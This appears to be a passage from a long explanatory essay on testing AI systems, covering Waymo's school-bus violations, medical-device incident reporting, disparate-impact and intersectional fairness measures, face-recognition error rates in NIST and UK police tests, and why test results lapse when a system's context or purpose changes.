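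Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the same missing number. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo accounts for a tiny share of both those passes and the traffic. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymo cars "were not learning". Unlike a ticket, which changes one driver's behavior, a software update can correct a whole fleet or introduce a new fault across it.

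#### Tests to build from the case

The right behavior is unusually clear, because Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while the bus displays its signals. Testers could vary the following conditions:

- how long the bus stays, from a few seconds to ten minutes
- how many other vehicles pass it while the car waits (on January 12, four did so before the Waymo car moved)
- what is behind the car, including an ambulance with its siren on
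- whether the remote assistant's answer is right, wrong, late or missing

Someone other than the tester has to decide what should happen in the ambulance case, since moving could endanger a child and waiting could endanger a patient. In the case where the assistant gives a wrong answer, the designers have to decide whether a person may overrule cameras that still detect an extended stop arm.

### What reports on medical devices leave out

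The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades, including devices that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Doctors and patients can send reports voluntarily.

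A typical report names the device and its manufacturer, gives the date and type of event, assigns codes to the device problem and the patient's injury, and describes what happened in a few paragraphs. It generally doesn't include the scan or readings that the algorithm received, and it may not identify the exact software version, so a tester can often learn that something went wrong but can't reconstruct the input. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety.

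The reports also don't show how often hospitals used the device. Suppose one AI tool for reading scans has 40 reports and another has 10. If hospitals used the first on 4 million patients and the second on 100,000, the rates are 1 and 10 reports per 100,000 patients, so the tool with fewer reports has the higher rate. These rates measure reports rather than harm. If hospitals report one event in five for the first tool and one in fifty for the second, the true rates differ by a factor of 100 rather than 10. The FDA warns against using these reports alone to calculate rates or compare devices.

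Errors by AI tools that read scans can also go unreported, because a missed tumor is much harder to notice than a false alarm. If the software misses a tumor and the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, nothing seems wrong at the time. The cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software.

### Why even 106,000 women were too few

A trial avoids these gaps because researchers know how many people took part and follow all of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual two radiologists working without it, in a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The important rare outcome was *interval cancer*, a cancer diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan and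 others weren't, so an interval cancer alone doesn't prove that the screening failed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI: 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. But the ratio between two counts this small is very uncertain. Its standard error on a logarithmic scale is about

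√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

which gives a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with a 35% reduction in interval cancers and with an 18% increase. That was enough for the trial's main purpose, which was to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more. It was not enough to show that AI lowers the rate.

If the true rates are the ones in the table, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total number of women matters less than the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175. A hospital will usually have far fewer adverse events of its own from which to judge whether an update made a tool safer.

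The individual cases are still useful for testing. Radiologists can look again at the earlier scans of the 82 women in the AI group, pick out the scans in which the cancer was already visible, and add them to the regression tests. This doesn't require knowing the rate, although the set will be much harder than ordinary screening cases.

### Who has to report what

ForHumanity's 2021 guidance describes an *Adverse Event Tracking System*, through which staff, customers, civil society groups and the general public can report problems. The algorithmic risk committee must set it up. Its scope is the whole AI system, not only the algorithm, and it can draw on social media and other open sources. The testing committee must make sure that someone acts on the reports, and must tell a designated officer every quarter what reports arrived and how the organisation responded.

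ForHumanity describes the events as ones that AI "contributed" to, which is narrower than the medical definition. A member of the public usually can't tell whether the AI contributed, so an organisation should accept the report first and investigate afterwards. The guidance gives the public a way to submit reports, but it doesn't clearly let them read other people's. If they can't, a second hospital with the same triage tool may not learn about the woman who collapsed until it has a similar case.

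The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to report to the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident*, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
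- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. Until it informs the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This protects the evidence that testers need, but it could delay an urgent repair.

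The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules took effect, the duty would cover few systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

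The definition of a serious incident leaves out most near misses. If a similar rule were the only source of reports in Austin, they would omit a car that passed a bus without hitting anyone. The Act requires Article 73 reports for AI medical devices only when fundamental rights are breached, because EU device law has its own reporting system. An injury from a triage tool that counts as a medical device would be reported through that system.

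### Preparing for the last accident

A common objection to building tests from past events is that they only prepare a system for the same events. Waymo's record gives this objection some support. In 2026 the company recalled thousands of robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Tests with school buses would not have revealed this problem.

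The usual reply is that testers also vary the event they replay, including in ways that have not happened yet. Angell and colleagues' work on language models gives this some support, because rewording a harmful request exposed a serious weakness that the original wording had hidden. But the rewordings were all versions of the same request, so they exposed more ways to reach one kind of failure, not a new kind.

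Other results are less favorable. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall about as well as chance. In Austin, violations continued after Waymo tested with several makes of bus. Neither result is a fair test of systematic variation, because OpenAI reused old prompts and Waymo's testing was limited to four hours in a parking lot.

A better trial would build variations from all the events reported up to some date and count how many of the following year's failures they would have caught. It would compare that count with the number caught by an equal number of tests written without the reports. In the school-bus case, testers who varied only the bus, the road and the traffic would have missed the failure of January 12, because the car's mistake that day came from a person's answer.

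## Disparate impact and the worst-treated group

Tests built from past harm can still miss the people a system harms most if testers average the results over everyone. If the hospital told the hypothetical triage tool to rank patients over 80 lower to save beds, that would be intentional discrimination. *Disparate impact* is a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule applied to everyone, and it can occur without intent. A tool that relies heavily on fever can have this effect on the very old even if its developers never thought about age.

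Unequal accuracy is a separate problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients in each of two groups are urgent, and the tool sends 20 of every 100 in each group to "see at once". In the first group it picks all 20 urgent patients, but in the second it picks 10 urgent patients and 10 who could have waited. The two groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes, yet half the urgent patients in the second group are in the wrong queue.

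A perfectly accurate tool can also produce unequal rates. Very old patients are sicker on average, so a larger share of them should go to "see at once", and forcing the rates to match would be dangerous. For triage, it makes more sense to take only the patients who needed urgent care and compare the share the tool identified in each group. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) lists this measure as "equal opportunity" and the plain comparison of favourable outcomes as "demographic parity".

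### The four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the best-treated group. Suppose an employer selects 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 12 of 30 from another:

48 ÷ 80 = 0.60
12 ÷ 30 = 0.40
impact ratio = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 under which a ratio below four fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of disparate impact in hiring. This employer's ratio is below that threshold, but selecting three more people from the second group would raise it to 0.83.

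With numbers this small, the shortfall could be luck. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap of at least 20 points would occur about 6% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.67, but luck could not plausibly explain the gap. The 1978 guidelines let agencies disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference was statistically significant.

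The rule works poorly when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. Suppose the triage tool recognises 98% of urgent patients under 65 and 90% of those over 85. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above 0.80. But the tool misses 2% of the younger group and 10% of the older group, so an urgent patient over 85 is five times as likely to be left waiting.

Differences and ratios can even rank the same systems in opposite orders. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compare published results for five face-recognition algorithms. These are two of them, tested on Asian women and men:

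| | Correct, women | Correct, men | Difference | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 65.0% | 79.8% | 14.8 points | 1.7 |
| Algorithm 5 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 6.8 points | 3.1 |

Algorithm 1 has the largest difference of the five and the smallest ratio. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose a third measure, the number of people a tester would need in order to detect the gap. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂ it is

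N = ½ × [c ÷ (arcsin √ε₁ - arcsin √ε₂)]²

where c depends only on how much certainty the tester wants. A small N means a large bias. By this measure Algorithm 5 is the least biased of the five on Asian faces and Algorithm 1 comes second. The formula is tidy, but it can't settle which kind of gap matters. In triage I would expect most people to care about the ratio of missed emergencies and about how many patients those misses add up to, so testers should publish the underlying rates and let readers calculate both.

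### Where two groups overlap

With more than two groups, the usual approach is to compare the highest rate with the lowest. Ghosh and colleagues apply this to *intersections*, groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older Black women. Their measure is the lowest intersection's rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equality and 0 means the worst possible gap.

The triage tool shows why the intersections matter. Infections cause less fever in the very old, and clip-on oxygen sensors tend to overstate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. In a simplified example, four women have the same serious infection and a true oxygen level of 88%, and the tool chooses "see at once" if the temperature is at least 38.5 °C or the oxygen reading is below 90%.

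| Patient | Temperature | Oxygen reading | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, aged 40 | 39.0 °C | 88% | See at once |
| Black, aged 40 | 39.0 °C | 91% | See at once |
| White, aged 85 | 37.5 °C | 88% | See at once |
| Black, aged 85 | 37.5 °C | 91% | Within the hour |

The tool detects the infection if a patient shows either warning sign, and only older Black women show neither. If one in ten of the older patients is Black, the tool misses 10% of older women with this infection. A breakdown by age alone would not show that it misses every older Black woman who has it.

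Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They measured how often it predicted failure for people who passed.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Black | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| White | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Women as a whole fare better than men, but the rate for Black women is more than twice the rate for all men. The ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest is 0.36 by sex alone and 0.04 across the eight intersectional groups.

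The ratio of 0.04 is fragile. The unrounded rate for Asian women, 0.002398, matches one mistake among 417 people. If those were the counts, a second mistake would have left White women with the lowest rate and raised the ratio to 0.06.

### How chance creates a worst-treated group

Suppose a tool treats 20 groups identically, and everyone has a 50% chance of selection. A tester samples 50 people from each group. The typical error in one group's measured rate is

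√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.071

or about 7 points. The highest and lowest of 20 such measurements are on average about 3.7 typical errors apart, so the expected gap is 26 points. The tester will see something like 63% for the luckiest group and 37% for the unluckiest, an impact ratio of 0.58, from a tool with no disparity at all. If the same 1,000 people formed two groups of 500, the expected gap would be only 2.5 points.

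Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that every summary measure they could find in research papers and fairness software overstates the true disparity on average, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest group values. A company might therefore "fix" a fair model and make it less accurate for everyone. It might also conclude that a model treats languages less equally than age groups only because there are more languages.

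Their remedy uses the variance, the average squared distance of the groups' rates from their mean. Its upward bias has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 20 groups, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.005. If the tester measures a variance of 0.009, subtracting 0.005 leaves 0.004, and the typical distance from the mean falls from 9.5 points to 6.3. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues report zero.

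Testers also need to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. A common method, the *bootstrap*, repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected and recalculates the figure each time. But every redraw adds its own noise to the noise in the original sample, so one subtraction is no longer enough. For a group of n people with true rate μ, the combined sampling variance is

2μ(1 - μ)/n - μ(1 - μ)/n²

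which is nearly double the original. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this larger amount. They tested the method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. A 95% interval should contain the true variance about 95% of the time.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
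| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals never included the right answer. The correction also changed the conclusion on real data, where a model used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. The model's ability to recognise high earners had seemed to differ clearly by race and by age, but after the correction the data were compatible with no difference.

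They were also compatible with some difference. Variance can also obscure how badly the worst-treated group fares. If a tool is right for 90% of people in 19 groups and 60% in the twentieth, the standard deviation is under 7 points, even though the twentieth group is 30 points behind the others. A tester who finds an alarming group should collect new cases from it. If the group's 37% was bad luck, the next sample will probably be close to 50%.

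### Leaving small groups out

Dropping small groups is the simplest way to avoid noisy results, but they may have the most to lose. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving these groups out can marginalise them further. Ghosh and colleagues say that merging them into one general "protected" category can hide the same problem.

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but may leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in that category and their selection rate.

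A percentage is the wrong test for whether an auditor may omit a group's ratio, because the ratio's uncertainty depends on the number of people in the group. Among 5,000 applicants, a group of 90 is under 2%, so the auditor may omit its ratio. This holds even if the employer selects 9 of the 90 and half of everyone else, a gap more than seven times the standard error. Among 100 applicants, a group of three is over 2%, so the auditor must publish its ratio even though one decision could change it greatly.

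The law also doesn't require ratios by age or disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recounts in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) that when advocates asked why the law omitted disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

Few audits have become public. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken New York City's audit law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Employers with poor impact ratios also have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance.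 State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may interview only the top 2%, and a published ratio above 0.80 doesn't show that the tool is fair at that cutoff.

### Why gaps widen at high cut-offs

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) lower. The table gives each cut-off as a distance from the higher group's average.

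| Cut-off | Higher group above it | Lower group above it | Impact ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 7.9 points |
| 1 standard deviation up | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 | 4.4 points |
| 2 standard deviations up | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 | 0.9 points |
| 3 standard deviations up | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.51 | 0.07 points |

The same tool passes the four-fifths rule at the average and fails it further out. At a score t, the lower group's curve is

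e^(-0.2t - 0.02)

times as high as the other group's, and this factor shrinks as t grows. The difference in percentage points shrinks too, because hardly anyone from either group is left. A tester who watches only that difference would conclude that a stricter cut-off had made the tool fairer.

The pattern depends on the shape of the curves. If the lower group's scores are also 20% more spread out, a larger share of that group exceeds the cut-off at two standard deviations (3.3%, compared with 2.3% of the other group), despite its lower average. Testers can't work out the ratio at an extreme cut-off from the averages, so they have to measure it there.

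### Face recognition at a single threshold

Face-recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. It can make a *false match*, linking photographs of two different people, or a *miss*, failing to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

A face recognition system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, shows the effect of this on one algorithm from 2023. NIST set the algorithm's threshold to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, then compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

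| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the young Polish men. The overall figure does not show this gap between groups defined by sex, age and region together.

Misses and false matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, reports that misses depend strongly on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera can catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. False-match rates differ between groups even with excellent photos, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that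 explanation.

Young people have more false matches, and their faces change quickly, which can also cause algorithms to miss true matches. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when it searched for them ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. Recognition works best between the ages of 30 and 60, although Grother reports that ageing affects some algorithms much less than others.

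#### Searching a database

Police and border agencies often compare one photograph with a whole database. If each comparison has a false-match probability f and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 - (1 - f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. With 500 known cheats in a casino's database and a false-match rate of one in a million, one innocent visitor in 2,000 triggers an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, that is five false alarms.

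The make-up of the database also affects how many false matches each group receives. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. False matches happen only within groups, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons for the smaller group and 1 in 10 million for the larger. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of them in the database, produces about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

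NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that one algorithm's false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST's test database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to those numbers, adjusting for them leaves a gap of roughly 60-fold. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Large disparities are therefore specific to particular products, which a buyer can avoid.

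NIST summarises each algorithm by dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The test uses more than 850,000 search photographs, so chance inflates this ratio much less than it would in a small audit. But these one-to-many results cover only adults and don't separate them by age, so they don't show error rates for children or the oldest adults.

### The software UK police use

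British police search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use a version of Cognitec's facial recognition software that the company released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The test in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, the rates were:

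| Person in the search photograph | False positives |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The overall figure for Black people understates the false positive rate for Black women and overstates it for Black men, because nearly all the false positives came from searches for women. The harm falls mainly on people in the database, whom an officer may investigate by mistake. The exact ratio between the rates for Black and White people is unreliable, since a rate of 0.04% in so few searches amounts to about one false positive, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

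At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it failed to return the right person in 13% of searches for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. Raising the threshold had replaced a disparity in false positives with a disparity in misses. Which is worse depends on the use, because a miss may help a guilty suspect and fail the victim, while a false positive can lead police to an innocent person.

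The absence of false positives in the test does not rule them out in use. If Black women accounted for searches in proportion to their numbers among the volunteers, about 590 searches were of Black women, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on their false-positive rate. The real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. For software whose false positives increase with database size, a threshold that was safe in the test may not be safe in use.

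These results don't separate out the oldest people. The top age band runs from 42 to 76, and only a quarter of the volunteers were 42 or older. The band's very low rate doesn't contradict NIST's finding about women over 65, because the band groups those women with people in their forties and the database contains relatively few older faces they could be confused with.

#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 95.3% of Black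 men and 90.2% of Black women.

This is a large improvement, though a perfect score suggests that the test was too easy to reveal differences between the groups. The volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed, but police often start with images from security cameras or doorbells. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can cause false matches. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026.

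The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test makes significance harder to reach, so a system with real differences can qualify because too few searches were run. Highest-lowest gaps have the opposite problem, since a smaller test makes a fair system look worse. A better standard would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough searches to rule out anything larger.

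A safe threshold helps only if the police use it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued for overturning a measure that had reduced the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says that trained staff check every result and seek other evidence before acting. Those checks should reduce the harm, but the laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show by how much.

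### The law in the United States and the EU

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores unrelated to the jobs it was filling. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

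Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give these cases the lowest possible priority, and the federal employment commission told its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. But an executive order can't repeal the 1991 law, so workers can still sue. Applicants over 40 are suing the software company Workday over its screening tools, and in May 2025 a federal judge let them proceed together.

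EU law calls the same idea *indirect discrimination*. It prohibits an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It sets no four-fifths threshold. Coverage varies by characteristic. The EU directive on race extends to healthcare, but the one on age covers only employment, so it wouldn't apply to the triage tool's treatment of the very old. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule can't discriminate on the combination of two characteristics if it doesn't discriminate on either one alone. The older Black woman in the triage example might struggle to prove discrimination under that ruling.

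The AI Act adds a duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission proposed postponing this duty along with other rules for high-risk systems.

### Arguments for and against the doctrine

Supporters argue that intent is hard to prove and, with a trained model, may not exist. Nobody decided that the triage tool should neglect old people with infections. Removing a characteristic from the inputs doesn't solve this, because a model can pick up much the same information from a postcode or a medical history. Looking at outcomes lets the affected people challenge the tool without access to its code or its developers' emails.

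Critics reply that unequal outcomes often have causes other than the practice being challenged. If schools serve one group badly, an accurate test of arithmetic will have a disparate impact, and the employer has to defend itself over a gap it didn't cause. They also fear that employers will quietly use quotas to avoid lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided a related case in 2009, after New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The court ruled that discarding the results discriminated against the white and Hispanic candidates who passed.

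The business-necessity defence partly addresses the first objection, because an employer may keep an arithmetic test for a job that needs arithmetic. But defending a test in court is expensive, so a cautious employer may drop a good test. Lum and colleagues describe gaps that arise by chance, which strengthen the critics' case against crude ratios. These chance gaps are a reason to measure better, but large gaps that persist in large samples should not be ignored.

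Much of the dispute concerns selection rates, where people disagree about the right rates. It applies less to error rates. Someone can argue that an employer should hire more people from one group because more of them are qualified. No comparable argument supports wrongly matching a 70-year-old Nigerian woman's photograph to a stranger's more often than a 30-year-old Polish man's, because in both cases the photographs show two different people.

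## Why test results lapse when scope, context or purpose changes

A test result describes a system in a particular use, and it can stop being true when either changes. For example, the face-recognition threshold that gave no false positives against 180,000 custody photographs may give some against 19 million, even if the software stays the same.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a formula from safety-critical software that shows what a result depends on. For a system that always gives the same output for the same input,

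failure probability = Σ P(x) × O(x, f(x))

Here *x* is an input, P(x) is how often it occurs in use, and f(x) is the system's output. O is the oracle's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every input the system may receive. Each of the four kinds of change mainly affects one part of the formula.

| Change | ForHumanity's definition | What it alters | Triage example |
|---|---|---|---|
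| Scope | The system's boundaries: what it covers and what it doesn't | The set of inputs in the sum | The hospital adds children |
| Nature | "The forces and processes that influence and control the variables and features" | f, the system itself | The vendor replaces the model |
| Context | The circumstances of use, including location, jurisdiction, behaviour and inputs | P, how often each input occurs | A rural clinic installs the tool |
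| Purpose | The system's aim or goal | O, what counts as a failure | The tool's advice becomes automatic routing |

The definition of nature is hard to apply because, taken literally, it could include the weather. A more practical question is what kind of system this is, including the model and the software and equipment around it.

The invented triage tool accepts patients aged 18 and over and declines anyone younger. If the hospital extends it down to newborns, the 18 added ages bring 96,678 new combinations of age, temperature and oxygen. The adult results still hold as long as nobody retrains the model, but some old tests now have the wrong expected output. The test for a 17-year-old, for example, expects the tool to decline the patient, when it should now pick a queue. The tool may also need a more precise age than whole years. A temperature of 38 °C is an emergency in a two-week-old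 baby and usually much less worrying in an 11-month-old, but the tool receives an age of 0 for both.

When the vendor replaces the model, the test inputs and expected outputs are still valid, but the recorded results apply only to the old model. A lower overall error rate doesn't make up for the missing results. Suppose the old model made 200 mistakes on 10,000 patients and the new one makes 150. All 150 could involve patients the old model got right, and the nurses would have no experience of catching those mistakes.

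At the rural clinic, the tool assigns each combination of readings to the same queue as before. But more patients arrive very cold, or very ill after a long journey, so the old overall failure rate no longer applies.

Routing patients automatically doesn't change the tool's inputs or outputs. Suppose the tool wrongly sends 20 of 10,000 patients to "can wait" and a nurse corrects 18 of those mistakes, so two patients wait when they shouldn't. Without the nurse, all 20 do, though the tool's accuracy hasn't changed. It is also riskier for the tool to decline a case if no nurse is there to take over.

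RWJBarnabas, a US hospital group, made a similar change when it connected a risk score from the medical-records company Epic to an automatic alert that calls in a rapid response team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) adds that the teams were also called out more often. The study found an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. Still, turning a score into an action can go well. Testers couldn't have learned this from the score's accuracy, which doesn't measure the effect of bringing help sooner or of taking a team away from other patients for a false alarm.

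### A change that fits two headings

Suppose the hospital buys new oxygen clips that read two points too high. Under ForHumanity's wording, this is a change of nature because the clip influences a variable. It is also a change of context because context includes the system's inputs.

The answer depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. If the clip is part of the system, f has changed, and the tester should repeat the tests that start from a real patient's finger. If the system is only the model, its output for a reading of 91% is the same as before, but a patient with that reading now has a true level of 89%, so the old expected queue may be wrong. A tester who classifies the change as only one type could miss its other effects, so it is safer to check whether each part of the formula has changed.

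### Reweighting an old result

For a pure change of context, testers can sometimes update a result without running anything. Suppose tests at the city hospital found that the tool fails on 0.1% of typical patients and 5% of extreme ones. Extreme patients make up 2% of arrivals in the city and 20% at the rural clinic:

city: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%
rural clinic: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

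The overall failure rate rises from about 0.2% in the city to 1.1% at the clinic, even though the tool is the same. Extreme patients account for half the failures in the city and 93% at the clinic.

The calculation also magnifies any uncertainty about the failure rate among extreme patients. If the 5% came from 10 failures among 200 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. In the city, that puts overall failure between 0.15% and 0.28%, which hardly matters. At the clinic the range is 0.6% to 1.9%, so a test that was large enough for the city hospital may be too small for the clinic.

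Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. "Extreme" is a broad class, though, and the clinic's extreme patients may be worse off than the city's. Suppose the tool fails on 2% of mildly extreme patients and 17% of severely extreme ones. In the city, 80% of the extreme patients are mild cases, which gives the measured 5%. If only 40% are mild at the clinic, the rate for the class is

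0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 17% = 11%

and overall failure is about 2.3%, twice the forecast. Splitting the class in two would fix this, but only if the tester knows which split matters and has enough patients in each part.

The calculation also does not work when a new class appears. Carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, makes many oxygen clips show a healthy reading. If the city test included no patients with it, the tester has no failure rate to reweight for that class. Zhao writes, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions." The tester can still calculate a range for the overall failure rate. If 1% of the clinic's patients belong to untested classes and the forecast of 1.08% holds for the rest, the overall rate is between 1.07% and 2.07%.

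### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

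In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

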